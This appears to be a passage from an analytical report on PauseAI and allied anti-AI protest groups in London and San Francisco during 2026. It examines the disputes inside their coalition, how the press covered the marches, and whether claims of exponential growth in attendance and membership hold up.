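The other changes were smaller. PauseAI had first promised "talks by scientists who deeply understand the technology and its risks", but the second version promised speeches by "people" who did. The new wording was more accurate, since the best-documented guest speakers were a specialist in the digital economy and a philosopher. PauseAI also added links to the websites of its British chapter and its partner, Pull the Plug.

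The wording of the demand itself did not change between the two versions. It opens with the risk of human extinction and ends with the pause in principle. Neither version mentions that Pull the Plug wanted binding citizens' assemblies, although both announce an assembly at the end of the march where people would "reflect on how AI makes us feel". Pull the Plug's own form did not mention extinction, a pause or PauseAI. It wrote about people losing creativity, security and connection because of a few technology companies.

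People who signed up through one group could therefore arrive knowing little about what the other wanted. Miller partly intended this when he kept the two sign-up pages separate, and PauseAI's message did stay clear in writing. Keeping it clear was harder at the march, where both audiences heard the same speakers.

### The dispute over the coalition

The safety-minded marcher complained of generic left-wing hostility to big technology companies, objecting more to its being generic than to its politics. The marcher supported a treaty despite expecting it to harm the economy and require more government oversight than they liked, because extinction would be worse. They had hoped to join a crowd making that argument, but felt that the other groups were not really cooperating with people like them.

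Other safety campaigners had expected something like this. One of them, replying to Miller before the march, gave the most substantial reason for staying separate. The campaigner argued that preventing a catastrophe would require drastic policies, such as negotiating a pause with China or forbidding private individuals to own more than eight of the chips that train AI. Politicians would consider such policies only if they understood that companies are trying to build something far more capable than any human. A broad coalition would help if campaigners already had a popular policy that would prevent a catastrophe and needed numbers to support it. But the campaigner said they were still trying to get people to understand the problem, and speeches about present harms made that harder.

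A coalition could also win the wrong policies. Before the march, *What are some criticisms of PauseAI?* argued that there are so many possible AI policies that an alliance of artists, environmentalists and others could easily settle on some that have little to do with extinction, such as restrictions on image generators. Some could even backfire by strengthening the largest companies and discouraging independent research. Rules that only rich companies can afford to follow might do that. The paper also called protesting about AI premature, like holding an Extinction Rebellion protest in the mid-nineteenth century. That objection has aged badly, but the point about policies doesn't depend on it.

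PauseAI also risks losing supporters. The marcher was willing to consider another PauseAI protest, but probably not one organised jointly with a group they disliked. Many of PauseAI's earliest protesters held similar views, and Miller says it has only about 100 volunteers in Britain who will fairly reliably turn up when asked. Losing many of them would seriously weaken its protests.

Organisers and volunteers reply that the march was never mainly for people who already fear extinction. A full-time PauseAI volunteer told the marcher that the audience was the general public, journalists, and the politicians who hear from them. Most people have hardly thought about superintelligence and are unlikely to start by reading a specialist forum. *You should come to the AI protest* makes the same case for the San Francisco march. It accepts that some people will come because of data centres' water use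 or the harm chatbots do to children, and argues that meeting them is a good chance to influence conversations outside the usual circles.

In *One year of PauseAI UK*, Miller also calls fears about jobs and autonomous weapons a "stepping stone" towards facing the risk of extinction. Losing a job is easier to picture than a superintelligence, so PauseAI presents all these dangers on one scale, getting worse as AI becomes more powerful. The volunteer thought a feeling of powerlessness could be a stepping stone too. Somebody who resents having AI imposed on them at work has already begun to think about who is in control, and might then ask whether anyone will stay in control.

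There is a little evidence for this. Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, found in research seen by Transformer that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat, so Irina Tavera chose well when she talked about them outside OpenAI. But seeing AI as a threat is only the first part of Miller's argument. Nobody seems to have checked whether people who came to the march over data centres or copyright later became more worried about extinction or joined PauseAI.

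Miller also recognises the danger that his critics describe. He writes that campaigners often have a short-term incentive to weaken their demands, and that doing so would draw attention away from the worst risks. He regards the name PauseAI as a safeguard, because a group cannot easily drop its main demand when that demand is in its name. But the name does not specify why AI should be paused. A pause to protect illustrators' incomes could have very different terms from one to prevent extinction, and a politician who agreed to the first might think nothing more was needed.

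PauseAI UK tries to sound measured, use politically neutral language and avoid taking sides between parties. The chant telling "techbros" to get back in the basement plainly broke those rules. The host used this kind of language as well as guest speakers, and Evans heard the host ask about "the tech bros" at the opening rally. PauseAI UK's members argued about the word in their group chat for days afterwards, and one participant thought that those who opposed using it had won.

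One reader of the marcher's account thought all of this was unavoidable, because protest is a left-wing medium and the people who are good at it think differently from those who worry about superintelligence. Another pointed to the March for Life, an American anti-abortion demonstration that has drawn more than 100,000 people every year for two decades. Conservatives evidently can march in large numbers, in their own style. PauseAI could presumably develop its own style too, but it would have to supply the speakers and write the chants. One marcher tried a chant on the way to the assembly, about everyone dying if anyone builds superintelligence, and some people joined in.

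The critics are right that the speeches did not make PauseAI's case well, but PauseAI could not have filled the street with only people who already agreed with it, as its defenders say. It could keep the coalition and insist on more of the speaking time, or at least ask every speaker to explain why slowing down would help with their particular concern. It could also campaign for policies that address both present harms and future risks. *One year of PauseAI UK* mentions a British law making developers liable for harm their AI causes, which PauseAI UK had just begun to promote with other organisations. Liability would matter to an artist or a parent now. No court could award damages after an extinction, but the law would still give companies a reason to be more careful with future systems.

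PauseAI UK called its next big London march the "March Against AI Extinction", a name that clearly distinguishes it from a general complaint about technology companies. Miller announced it for 21 November, apparently in 2026, and hoped that almost everyone in London's AI safety community would come. The name probably pleased marchers concerned about safety, but it offers less of an entry point for people who mainly worry about data centres.

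## What press reports say about the movement's growth

Press reports of the King's Cross march suggest that the movement is growing fast, but most of their evidence is a comparison with one protest eight months earlier. Will Douglas Heaven of MIT Technology Review looked back furthest, to 2023. The broader claims about growth came mainly from organisers, especially Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK.

### Heaven's three protests

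Heaven followed the march to the church hall in Bloomsbury. Infotechzy's *I checked out one of the biggest anti-AI protests ever* (2026), a blog's copy of his article, appears to preserve an early version. Other copies have "yet" in the headline instead of "ever", which suggests that bigger protests will follow. Both headlines describe the march as one of the biggest anti-AI protests, whereas the organisers billed it as the largest of its kind.

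The text also changed. In the early version, protesters hoped to use a "groundswell" to push for regulation, but a later version has "publicity" instead. The later word is safer because a march can win publicity in an afternoon, while Heaven had no way of measuring a build-up of public feeling from the street.

Heaven wrote that the worries about AI were familiar, but that protest movements could now bring out significant crowds. He cited three protests. In May 2023, two or three people heckled an audience of hundreds outside a London lecture hall where Sam Altman was speaking. In June 2025, PauseAI drew a few dozen people to Google DeepMind. In February 2026, Heaven watched a couple of hundred people march through King's Cross, which felt to him like "a significant escalation".

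He clearly saw the Altman protest and the march himself. He doesn't say whether he was at the DeepMind protest in June 2025, so his figure of "a few dozen" may be second-hand.

His figure for May 2023 is probably too low. In a Fortune report published the same day, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman credits Elon Musk with teaching him the importance*, Kahn (2023) described "a half-dozen young men" with signs beside the queue for a 985-seat auditorium at University College London (UCL). In an article copied by the website Techyes, The Verge's reporter described "a handful of protesters". Notes made on the day are usually more reliable than a memory almost three years old, though Heaven may have passed when fewer people were there. Starting from six people instead of two or three cuts the apparent growth by at least half.

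The Altman protest was not PauseAI's either. Alistair Stewart, who helped organise it, told Kahn that his group shared many goals with PauseAI but was not affiliated with it. PauseAI lists the protest among its past events but marks it "not officially PauseAI". The distinction was small, because Stewart had organised the first PauseAI protest outside DeepMind only days before, and at UCL he asked for much the same thing, a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4 until researchers had solved alignment.

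The three events Heaven included are a poor guide to PauseAI's own growth. A separate group heckled Altman, PauseAI held the DeepMind protest at the end of a training conference, and a coalition organised the march. Including all three was still reasonable, because Heaven was writing about anti-AI protesters in general.

Heaven's examples also skip the two years between May 2023 and June 2025. The milestones PauseAI lists for that period mostly show the campaign spreading to new places, while reporters counted about 20 people at its London protests of May 2024 and February 2025. Leaving out those protests makes attendance seem to climb throughout, but it could equally have been flat for a while and then jumped when PauseAI started holding conferences and working with other groups.

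### Miller's "somewhat exponential path"

In the strongest statement about growth in Heaven's article, Miller told him that PauseAI had been growing very rapidly and appeared to be on "a somewhat exponential path, matching the progress of AI itself". Exponential growth means growth by the same percentage in each period, so each period adds more people than the last.

Heaven gave no figures to support or challenge this claim. He then described Miller's doctoral research at Oxford in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside AI models, and Miller's fear that the technology may always be beyond human control. Leaving out figures is reasonable in a short report about a march, but the quotation therefore shows only what Miller believed, and its appearance in a respected magazine does not confirm it.

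Miller also said it on the phone the day before the march, so he cannot have based it on the turnout. He knew about the June 2025 protest, the Brussels protest that Monday and the sign-ups for Saturday's march. He may have meant any of these or PauseAI's membership, and they could all have been growing at different rates.

The comparison with AI is even harder to test. Researchers measure AI progress in many ways, such as test scores, computing power and the length of tasks a system can finish, and these do not all improve at the same speed. Unless Miller specifies a measure, almost any rapid growth in PauseAI could fit the comparison.

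He used the comparison again in September 2026, after a protest outside Downing Street. He told Foot that PauseAI had grown "pretty steadily" for three years, along a curve that mimicked AI's, but that everything had changed the week before. Foot reported that tens of thousands of people had signed up in recent days, following news of AI agents hacking companies and warnings of a 10 percent chance of human extinction by the end of the decade. Foot did not give a source for the sign-up figure. If it is right, alarming news brought in far more people in a fortnight than three years of protests had, which does not fit a steady curve. Signing up also takes much less effort than going on a march.

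Local newspapers had been reporting growth for some time. In June 2025, three days before the DeepMind protest, the Islington Tribune printed a photograph with a caption saying that PauseAI's protests "have been growing since the first two-man demo". Later protests did have more than two people, but the London crowds had not grown in the past year. In the accompanying article, Foot wrote that PauseAI expected more than 100 people at the DeepMind protest. The highest estimate afterwards was about 75.

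### A large increase and a tiny crowd

Like Heaven, Transformer's reporter compared the march with the protest of the previous June, which drew a few dozen people, and called the march "far larger". The two reports agree but may not be independent. Neither reporter mentions having been at the June protest, and both could have got "a few dozen" from the same person.

Transformer's reporter, unlike Heaven, also called the numbers "tiny" beside some of the huge protests London had seen for other causes. Both comparisons are fair, because a campaign that starts with a few dozen people can grow several times over and still be too small for most politicians to notice.

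Miller told Transformer that the "tiny protest eight months ago" had been leading to this one, and that this one would be tiny compared with what came next. He had an obvious interest in predicting growth, but his prediction can be checked against the size of later protests.

The reporter was cautious about what the march meant for the future. The headline called the coalition "nascent", and the reporter found "some early indications" of links between groups that could lay the foundations for a mass movement. This claim is more about the variety of people involved than their number. The reporter noticed that many marchers were not following AI news, and Heaven met similar people. One was a chemistry researcher who wanted to make it illegal for companies to profit from AI. The researcher's complaints ranged from fake material that made academic sources hard to find to inaudible sound from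 data centres, which the researcher believed made people living nearby paranoid.

Another was a man who worked in finance and had come along with his roommate. He told Heaven that people sometimes don't have much to do on a Saturday, and that if the argument made sense to them they might come and see what it was like. The organisers had presented the march as a social event and invited anyone who was curious. His attendance is good evidence that the march reached people outside the usual circles, but weaker evidence of growing support, because he might have stayed at home if he had had other plans.

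Lloyd Evans's column for The Spectator doesn't compare the march with any earlier protest. The only suggestion of growth is the host's announcement of a record, which Evans quoted along with her attempts to get the crowd excited about free food. He thought the marchers' fears were old. He wrote that experts in the 1970s had predicted the silicon chip would leave virtually everyone in Britain idle by 1999, but new technology had instead created more work than it destroyed. His argument addresses whether the marchers were right about jobs, but not extinction or the movement's growth.

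Evans and Heaven also disagreed about the mood. Evans saw "tired, hungry, miserable activists" in the church hall, while Heaven found the march pleasant and even fun, with no sense of anger. Readers of the two reports would get opposite answers about whether people had enjoyed themselves enough to come back.

### What reporters saw and what organisers told them

Heaven, Evans and Transformer's reporter saw a crowd, counted or estimated some of it, and talked or listened to the people in it. To judge whether the movement had grown, they had to compare that crowd with an earlier protest, and they relied on other reporters or the organisers for any protest they had missed.

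Heaven attributed the claim of a record to the groups behind the march. Extinction Rebellion UK's volunteer wrote that the march was "the biggest ever protest about the use of AI" without attributing the claim.

Some coverage involved no first-hand observation. MLex, a news service for people who follow regulation, published the coalition's statement two days after the march, labelled as an official statement and preceded by a short summary. This brought the demands to readers who might matter to the campaign, but it does not independently confirm anything the organisers said.

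In *One year of PauseAI UK*, Miller also lists The Independent and The Wall Street Journal among the outlets that covered the march, but he doesn't describe what either reported. Their coverage could have been anything from a full article to a brief mention in a story about something else, like Platformer's mention of King's Cross. His list shows that PauseAI had attracted the attention of large newspapers, but not that either had found evidence of growth.

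Platformer's main story was about the protest outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters a few days later. The introduction said that the protest "suggests the backlash to military AI is growing", but Platformer's reporter described the crowd as "a small throng". One small crowd cannot show growth without an earlier crowd to compare it with, though the backlash may well have been growing, since the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic had just made military AI a major news story.

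### Why more coverage does not mean more supporters

Large news organisations were already covering AI protests when very few people attended them. By early 2024, PauseAI's protest page listed coverage by Politico and Euronews of the five-person protest in Brussels, and by Bloomberg and VentureBeat of the protest outside OpenAI. The table lists some of the coverage alongside the size of each protest.

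| Protest | People | Some of the outlets that covered it |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, London, May 2023 | 2 | Camden New Journal, Islington Tribune |
| Microsoft, Brussels, May 2023 | 5 | Politico, Euronews |
| Altman's talk at UCL, May 2023 | About 6 | Fortune, The Verge |
| OpenAI, San Francisco, February 2024 | "Dozens" | Bloomberg, VentureBeat |
| London, May 2024 | About 20 | TIME |
| Google DeepMind, London, June 2025 | A few dozen to 75 | Islington Tribune |
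| King's Cross, February 2026 | About 300 | MIT Technology Review, Transformer, The Spectator |

The table shows that coverage and attendance are only loosely connected, although it doesn't count every article. Fortune, The Verge and MIT Technology Review all had reporters at Altman's talk, or about one for every two protesters, a ratio that would have meant 150 reporters at the King's Cross march.

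The reporters had come to UCL for Altman, who was on a world tour and was due to have dinner with the prime minister. The protesters gave the story some conflict. Kahn's headline was about Elon Musk and living on Mars. Protesting at a famous person's event was clever publicity, but the attention reflected Altman's fame more than support for the protesters.

Foot's report on the two men outside DeepMind in 2023 shows another reason for the press interest. The men gave the newspaper a local angle on a worldwide story, and they talked mostly about how soon machines might match human intelligence. TIME's article on the May 2024 protests also went well beyond the protests themselves, describing the disagreement among three pioneers of modern AI over whether the technology could cause human extinction. Yann LeCun of Meta rejected the idea. A protest of 20 people gave TIME enough reason to cover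 that debate, which would have been no more newsworthy if 200 had attended.

Coverage of a protest also depends on what else is in the news. One PauseAI volunteer thought that the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and the war on Iran had reduced coverage of the King's Cross march. If so, the march got less coverage than its size deserved.

Organisers' lists of coverage also need to be read with care. PauseAI's list included podcast interviews with its founder and a TIME article that the group wrote itself. It also included Fortune and The Verge, probably for their reports from UCL. If so, PauseAI was counting coverage of a protest that the same page described as not officially its own.

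Coverage might still help a movement grow, because people cannot join a group they have never heard of. But reporters may be covering the protests because the protesters are unusual. In *One year of PauseAI UK*, Miller writes that the large number of first-time activists makes the protests more interesting to the media. A chemist or programmer at their first demonstration is a good subject for a reporter, but less so at the movement's tenth march than at its first. PauseAI's marches could therefore get less coverage even as they grow.

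## How fast attendance has grown

Joseph Miller wrote in June 2026 that attendance at PauseAI UK's protests had been doubling about every seven months, growth he called "(very) roughly exponential". That rate is about right as an average for London from late 2023 to February 2026, but attendance was flat for a long period and then rose suddenly. The average also treats everyone at the joint King's Cross march as part of PauseAI's turnout. The protests held later in 2026 fit a seven-month doubling on some attendance counts but not on others.

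### Calculating a doubling time

The doubling time is the time a quantity takes to double if it grows at a constant percentage rate. For two protests, the formula is:

doubling time = months elapsed ÷ log₂(later turnout ÷ earlier turnout)

The number of doublings is the base-2 logarithm (log₂) of the growth factor. A crowd that grows from 20 to 160 has grown eightfold, and log₂ 8 = 3, so it has doubled three times. If that takes 21 months, the doubling time is seven months.

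In London, about 20 people protested on 13 May 2024 and about 300 marched on 28 February 2026, 21.5 months later. The crowd was 15 times as large, so it doubled every 5.5 months on average. If only 150 of the marchers were with PauseAI, PauseAI's turnout was 7.5 times as large and doubled every 7.4 months. The table gives these and other London cases.

| Earlier protest | Later protest | Months elapsed | Doubling time in months |
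|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023, 2 people | February 2026, 300 | 33.3 | 4.6 |
| May 2024, 20 | February 2026, 300 | 21.5 | 5.5 |
| May 2024, 20 | February 2026, 150 | 21.5 | 7.4 |
| May 2024, 20 | February 2025, 20 | 8.9 | No growth |
| February 2025, 20 | June 2025, 75 | 4.6 | 2.4 |
| June 2025, 75 | February 2026, 300 | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| June 2025, 75 | February 2026, 150 | 8.0 | 8.0 |

Attendance was the same in February 2025 as in May 2024, so there is no doubling time for that period. Four months later the crowd had nearly quadrupled, but a PauseAI training conference had just brought about 60 volunteers to London.

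The estimated growth rate depends more on the starting point and on who is counted than on the exact size of the King's Cross march. If 200 people marched instead of 300, the doubling time since May 2024 would rise only from 5.5 to 6.5 months.

### The objection to seven months

The reader who questioned Miller about sign-ups also did not think attendance was clearly doubling every seven months. This reader estimated that roughly 20, 20, 40 and 150 people were specifically asking for a pause at four protests over two and a half years. Growth from 20 to 150 in 30 months is a doubling every 10.3 months on average. The number did not grow at first, then doubled once, then doubled almost twice more in the last eight months.

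The figure of 40 is puzzling because the same reader thought about 75 people came to the DeepMind protest in June 2025. Perhaps it leaves out some of the volunteers who were in town for the conference. It does not affect the 10.3-month figure, which depends only on the first and last numbers.

The reader's figures also suggest where Miller's seven-month doubling time came from. The reader thought turnout had been the same in November 2023 as in May 2024. If 20 people came in November 2023 and 300 came in February 2026, almost 28 months later, the crowd doubled every 7.1 months. If only 150 came in February 2026, it doubled every 9.6 months.

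Miller replied that the comments were "basically valid". He said he had not meant anyone to take the seven-month figure seriously, and that his main point was that the protests were growing and the growth was accelerating. The evidence supports that weaker claim much better. But if the percentage growth rate is itself rising, no single doubling time describes it, and a forecast based on one will be too low. The forecast will be too high if the recent rise came from one-off causes.

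Miller had used the number to describe how PauseAI might succeed. In one of his two scenarios, protests keep doubling every seven months until an AI catastrophe short of extinction alarms millions of people, and a million of them march in Westminster. Doubling alone would take almost seven years, until the end of 2032, to turn 300 marchers into a million. The reader calculated that the trend would produce about 10,000 marchers by February 2029, so the catastrophe would have to multiply the crowd by 100 to reach a million then.

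The reader gave the trend a 50 percent chance of continuing, a big enough catastrophe a 10 percent chance, and a government response a 10 percent chance. Multiplying these gives the scenario a 0.5 percent chance. Miller objected that the last two were not independent, because a government would be far more likely to act after a catastrophe. He also put the chance of the catastrophe at 30 percent. If the government then had a 50 percent chance of responding, the scenario would have a 7.5 percent chance. Miller's arithmetic is right, but all these probabilities are guesses.

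### San Francisco in March and July

Stop the AI Race, the group led by Michaël Trazzi, held the next sizeable march in San Francisco on 21 March 2026. The highest published attendance figure is "nearly 200" people. *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI* (Campbell, 2026), a local television report, described only "dozens" gathering outside Anthropic, where the march began. More people may have joined along the way.

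The Stop The AI Race event page shows that 189 people "went". That is probably the number who registered, and the figure of "nearly 200" could be the same number rounded up. If so, nobody published an independent count of the whole march.

The implied growth rate depends heavily on which earlier protest is used for comparison. PauseAI's San Francisco protest in October 2023 drew 30 to 40 people, so reaching 189 people 29 months later means attendance doubled every 11 to 13 months. Only about 12 people protested in the city in May 2024, and measuring from that protest gives a doubling time of 5.6 months. The slower rate is fairer because it compares two Saturday protests.

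Stop the AI Race marched again on Saturday 11 July, from OpenAI's office to Anthropic's headquarters. Sloan (2026), in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, described "a big crowd, numbering in the low hundreds". If attendance had doubled every seven months from 189 in March, it would have reached about 270 in July. Sloan's description fits 270 people, but it also fits 200, which would mean almost no growth since March.

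### The September surge

On 9 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic because he feared that AI could cause human extinction. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), an edition of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, describes a surge of public attention over the next few days and attributes part of it to calls for a slowdown by the heads of AI companies. According to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* (2026), worries about AI have "exploded into the global consciousness" since Coxon's warning.

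PauseAI responded with an emergency protest outside Downing Street. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* describes one of the organisers, Laiba Rehman, an astrophysics student who had put her degree on hold because she believed AI could wipe out humanity within two years. She had once hoped to find a way to extend human life, and she told the magazine that she cried about AI a few times a week.

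Foot, who quotes Miller speaking at the protest, dates it to Tuesday 15 September. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) dates it to Wednesday 16 September and connects it with another Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, who had said he saw a greater than 10 percent chance that AI could "kill all humans" within the next decade. Either one report has the wrong day or campaigners protested on both. Protests on consecutive days would not be surprising, since Miller had earlier imagined daily protests outside Downing Street after a serious AI incident.

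Neither report seems to give the size of the crowd at this protest, the first in London after the news broke. The government was paying attention to the subject. On the Tuesday, according to Foot, Louise Haigh, deputy to Prime Minister Andy Burnham, told the annual trade union congress that ministers needed to "heed the warnings" of people at the forefront of AI.

Foot reported tens of thousands of sign-ups, but not every protest drew a large crowd. On 20 October, six weeks after Coxon's resignation, about two dozen people gathered outside OpenAI in San Francisco to demand a freeze on AI development, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026). That is far fewer than marched in the city in March or July.

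Irreplaceable organised that protest as part of a walkout across 50 American cities and college campuses. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and trade union leaders had launched the group in August. If every city had drawn two dozen people, the total would have been about 1,200, but KQED counted only the crowd in San Francisco. Joining a walkout on a working day is also harder than joining a Saturday march.

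### PauseAI's march on 21 November

PauseAI held its next big London march on Saturday 21 November, from the BBC's headquarters to the entrance of Downing Street. This is the best test of Miller's trend because it was in the same city and on the same day of the week as the King's Cross march, which took place almost nine months earlier. If attendance doubled every seven months, it would grow from 300 to a little over 700 in that time.

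There are two published figures for the size of the crowd. Mills (2026) put it at around 1,000 in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, an article for the trade site Auton AI News. Turkey's state news agency, Anadolu Ajansı, put it at "yüzlerce" ("hundreds") in its report from London, *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*.

Neither is a firm count. Mills gives the figure of 1,000 without a source, in an article about a different march two weeks later. In the same sentence, Mills says that PauseAI called the event its largest rally to date, so the figure may be PauseAI's own. Anadolu Ajansı published its report the day after the march with several photographs, so its reporter was probably there. But the report also uses "yüzlerce" ("hundreds") for the King's Cross march, so we can't tell from it whether the crowd had grown.

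The two figures do not necessarily conflict, because an organiser might easily round a crowd of 800 or 900 up to 1,000. But a crowd in the hundreds could also be 300, which nobody could reasonably round up to 1,000.

The change of organiser also complicates the comparison, because a coalition organised the February march and PauseAI organised the one in November. The starting figure should be 300 for comparing the two crowds but about 150 for comparing PauseAI's own following, and the lower figure reduces the seven-month prediction to about 360. The table shows the doubling time for several possible turnouts in November.

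| People on 21 November | Doubling time in months, starting from 300 | Doubling time in months, starting from 150 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | No growth | 8.7 |
| 400 | 21 | 6.2 |
| 500 | 12 | 5.0 |
| 700 | 7.2 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 | 5.0 | 3.2 |

If about 1,000 people came, attendance grew faster than the seven-month doubling Miller claimed, from either starting point. If 400 came, the total crowd grew far more slowly than that, but PauseAI's own following grew slightly faster. Growth was slower on both measures only if fewer than about 360 people came, which "hundreds" does not rule out.

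Miller had also set a target that is easier to check. He wanted PauseAI UK's next big protest to be at least twice the size of the King's Cross march, which means at least 600 people. Mills's figure would comfortably meet that target, but the word Anadolu used is too vague to show whether the protest met it.

The evidence slightly favours the view that the crowd was larger than February's. Mills gives the only figure, and PauseAI had far more people to invite after September. But Mills's figure is unsourced and comes from a minor site, so it is weak support for the claim that attendance more than tripled in nine months.

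### Pull the Plug's march on 5 December

Two weeks later, on 5 December, Pull the Plug's second March Against the Machines followed the same route from the BBC to Downing Street. Murden and Mills both reported that hundreds of people attended.

PauseAI does not appear to have helped organise the February 2026 march. Murden names Pull the Plug as the organiser, and Mills adds Extinction Rebellion. Pull the Plug's sign-up page, *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, does not mention PauseAI, extinction or a pause. It invited people to choose a climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union or student bloc, or "other". Individual PauseAI supporters may have gone, but the march should not count towards PauseAI's attendance.

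The wider movement grew during the year. In February, the two groups and their partners together drew about 300 people at the peak. By the end of the year, each group could apparently draw hundreds on its own, at marches only two weeks apart. If each march had at least 200 people, their combined attendance was at least 400, with anyone who went to both counted twice. If attendance doubled every seven months from 300, it would reach about 750 by early December. The two marches' combined attendance would have exceeded that if PauseAI's had 1,000 people, but not if both were near the bottom of "hundreds".

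Many of the December marchers had come because of data centres. According to Murden, 35 people travelled by coach from north Devon, where they were fighting plans for a huge data centre near Great Torrington. That was more people than attended PauseAI's London protest in May 2024. Another group at the march opposed a data centre at the old Truman Brewery in east London. People who oppose a data centre near their homes have a reason to march whether or not AI models are improving, so this part of the movement could grow at a very different rate from PauseAI.

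### Sign-ups, members and volunteers

The best support for Miller's seven-month doubling time comes from PauseAI's registration figures. About 100 people signed up with PauseAI for the DeepMind protest in June 2025, and 227 did for the King's Cross march eight months later, which is a doubling every 6.8 months. These figures don't include sign-ups through other groups in the coalition. However, they cover only two events, and some people may have registered with PauseAI in February because other groups were going.

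Other measures describe PauseAI as an organisation. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, by two of its leaders, da Rui and Fournes, gives figures from mid-2026 as part of an appeal for funding. The table adds these to the other published numbers, which do not all measure the same thing.

| Date | What the figure counts | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
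| May 2023 | Members of PauseAI's Discord group | About 140 | Politico |
| September 2025 | PauseAI members worldwide | Over 600 | PauseAI |
| September 2025 | People who had signed its public statement | Over 700 | PauseAI |
| Mid-2026 | People applying to volunteer each month worldwide | About 200 | da Rui and Fournes |
| Mid-2026 | Paying members in France | Over 100 | da Rui and Fournes |
| June 2026 | British volunteers who fairly reliably take part when asked | About 100 | Miller |
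| June 2026 | British volunteers who give more than three hours a month behind the scenes | About 20 | Miller |
| September 2026 | People who had recently signed up to the campaign | Tens of thousands | Foot |

PauseAI doubled in size about every 13 months between 2023 and 2025, if its 2023 Discord group is comparable to its 2025 membership. It may not be, since anyone can join a Discord group and never return. That growth is much slower than doubling every seven months, and it fits the flat attendance of those years.

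The 200 monthly applications suggest faster growth by 2026. At that rate, 2,400 people would apply in a year, four times the whole membership of September 2025, though many applicants presumably never become active. Da Rui and Fournes do not say whether the monthly number was rising, so the growth may have been steady rather than exponential. They write that newcomers were already arriving faster than the federation as a whole could take them in, although some chapters could cope.

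There were far fewer active volunteers than later sign-ups. In Miller's other scenario for success, 10,000 dedicated volunteers in Britain, about 20 per constituency, would lobby Parliament on every AI question. If their number doubled every seven months, the 100 reliable volunteers would become 10,000 in just under four years. The 20 who worked behind the scenes would take more than five. Miller guessed that PauseAI UK had a 20 percent chance of reaching 10,000 before AI transforms society, or about 50 percent if it had ten staff. He counted anyone who gave five hours a month, including time at protests.

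The September figure is even harder to compare with the rest because Foot does not say whether people had joined PauseAI, subscribed to a newsletter or signed a petition, or how many of them lived in Britain. If 20,000 people signed up and 1,000 marched in November, the marchers equalled 5 percent of the sign-ups, and some of the marchers had surely been supporters already. The crowd at DeepMind in June 2025 equalled 60 to 75 percent of the people who had registered, but those people had signed up for a protest on a specific date and at a specific place.

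Research on other movements gives another reason to expect few of the new supporters to march. Da Rui and Fournes cite the sociologist Doug McAdam's 1986 study of Freedom Summer, a dangerous civil rights campaign in Mississippi in 1964. All the applicants believed in the cause. Those who went differed from those who withdrew mainly because they had friends who were going and experience of organising, not because they believed more strongly. Marching to Downing Street is far safer than Freedom Summer, so friends may matter less. But someone who joined PauseAI alone after reading the news probably still needs a friend or a local group to get them to march.

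### Why the crowds grew

Miller expects AI progress to be the main cause of PauseAI's growth. He pictures a bell curve of how much evidence people need before they worry about superhuman AI, with more of them becoming concerned as AI improves.

A bell curve does not normally produce a constant doubling time. If the evidence grows by one standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, every year, and the most easily convinced 0.13 percent of people are worried at the start, then 2.3 percent will be worried after one year, 16 percent after two and 50 percent after three. The number of worried people grows 17-fold in the first year, sevenfold in the second and threefold in the third. The doubling time would stay constant only if the evidence built up faster and faster. Miller may well expect this, since he thinks AI is improving exponentially, but his model does not guarantee it.

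In September 2025, PauseAI told its supporters about a measure of AI progress that had also been doubling every seven months, possibly every four more recently. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates how long a person would need for tasks that an AI system can complete half the time. For GPT-5, the estimate was 2 hours 17 minutes. Miller may have had this measure in mind when he compared PauseAI's growth with AI's, but the same doubling time wouldn't show that one caused the other.

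London's attendance figures are the main evidence that AI progress alone does not explain the growth in protest attendance. METR's trend implies that the length of tasks AI could complete grew about 2.4 times between May 2024 and February 2025, yet the London crowd stayed at about 20. AI progress may have made more people willing to protest, but something else was needed to get them to attend.

Organising effort explains the timing better. Miller called the low turnout in February 2025 a "genuine anomaly", saying he had been busy and had put far less work into it. He said attendance always correlates strongly with organising work. He started spending most of his time on PauseAI UK around June 2025, when attendance began to climb. In September 2025, PauseAI announced a grant from the Future of Life Institute and advertised four paid jobs, including leaders for its British and French chapters.

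PauseAI's training conferences, which had added to some of its earlier crowds, are part of this effort. Da Rui and Fournes write that about 80 people from 15 countries attended the one in Brussels in February 2026, just before the protest of about 100. The November march did not come right after a conference. PauseAI's *PauseCon London ’26* dates the next conference to 5 to 7 September, eleven weeks before the march and two days before Coxon resigned. Organisers who trained there may have recruited marchers later, but few visitors from abroad would still have been in London.

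The coalition accounts for much of the jump in February 2026, because PauseAI's partners seem to have supplied about half the marchers. A coalition can raise attendance quickly, but marching with the same partners again would not produce another such increase. If PauseAI drew several hundred people without these partners in November, its own following must have grown considerably.

A founding director of PauseAI Australia, commenting on da Rui and Fournes's article, estimated that about half the people who join PauseAI are much less interested in extinction, its main concern, than in other risks or grievances. Some of PauseAI's growth may therefore come from the same discontent that draws people to Pull the Plug's marches.

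Alarming news is the most convincing explanation for the September sign-ups, which came within days of Coxon's resignation. A few months earlier, da Rui and Fournes had described this kind of event as a "moment of the whirlwind", a phrase they borrowed from the writers Mark and Paul Engler. In such a moment, a sudden rush of people from far beyond a movement's usual supporters creates a brief chance for political change. They argued that only a movement that was already organised could use it.

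PauseAI was only partly ready. It had tested a rapid-response system once, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos model came out, and it held a protest at Downing Street within a week of Coxon's post. But it had few staff, and da Rui and Fournes had warned that it would run out of money in October without new funding.
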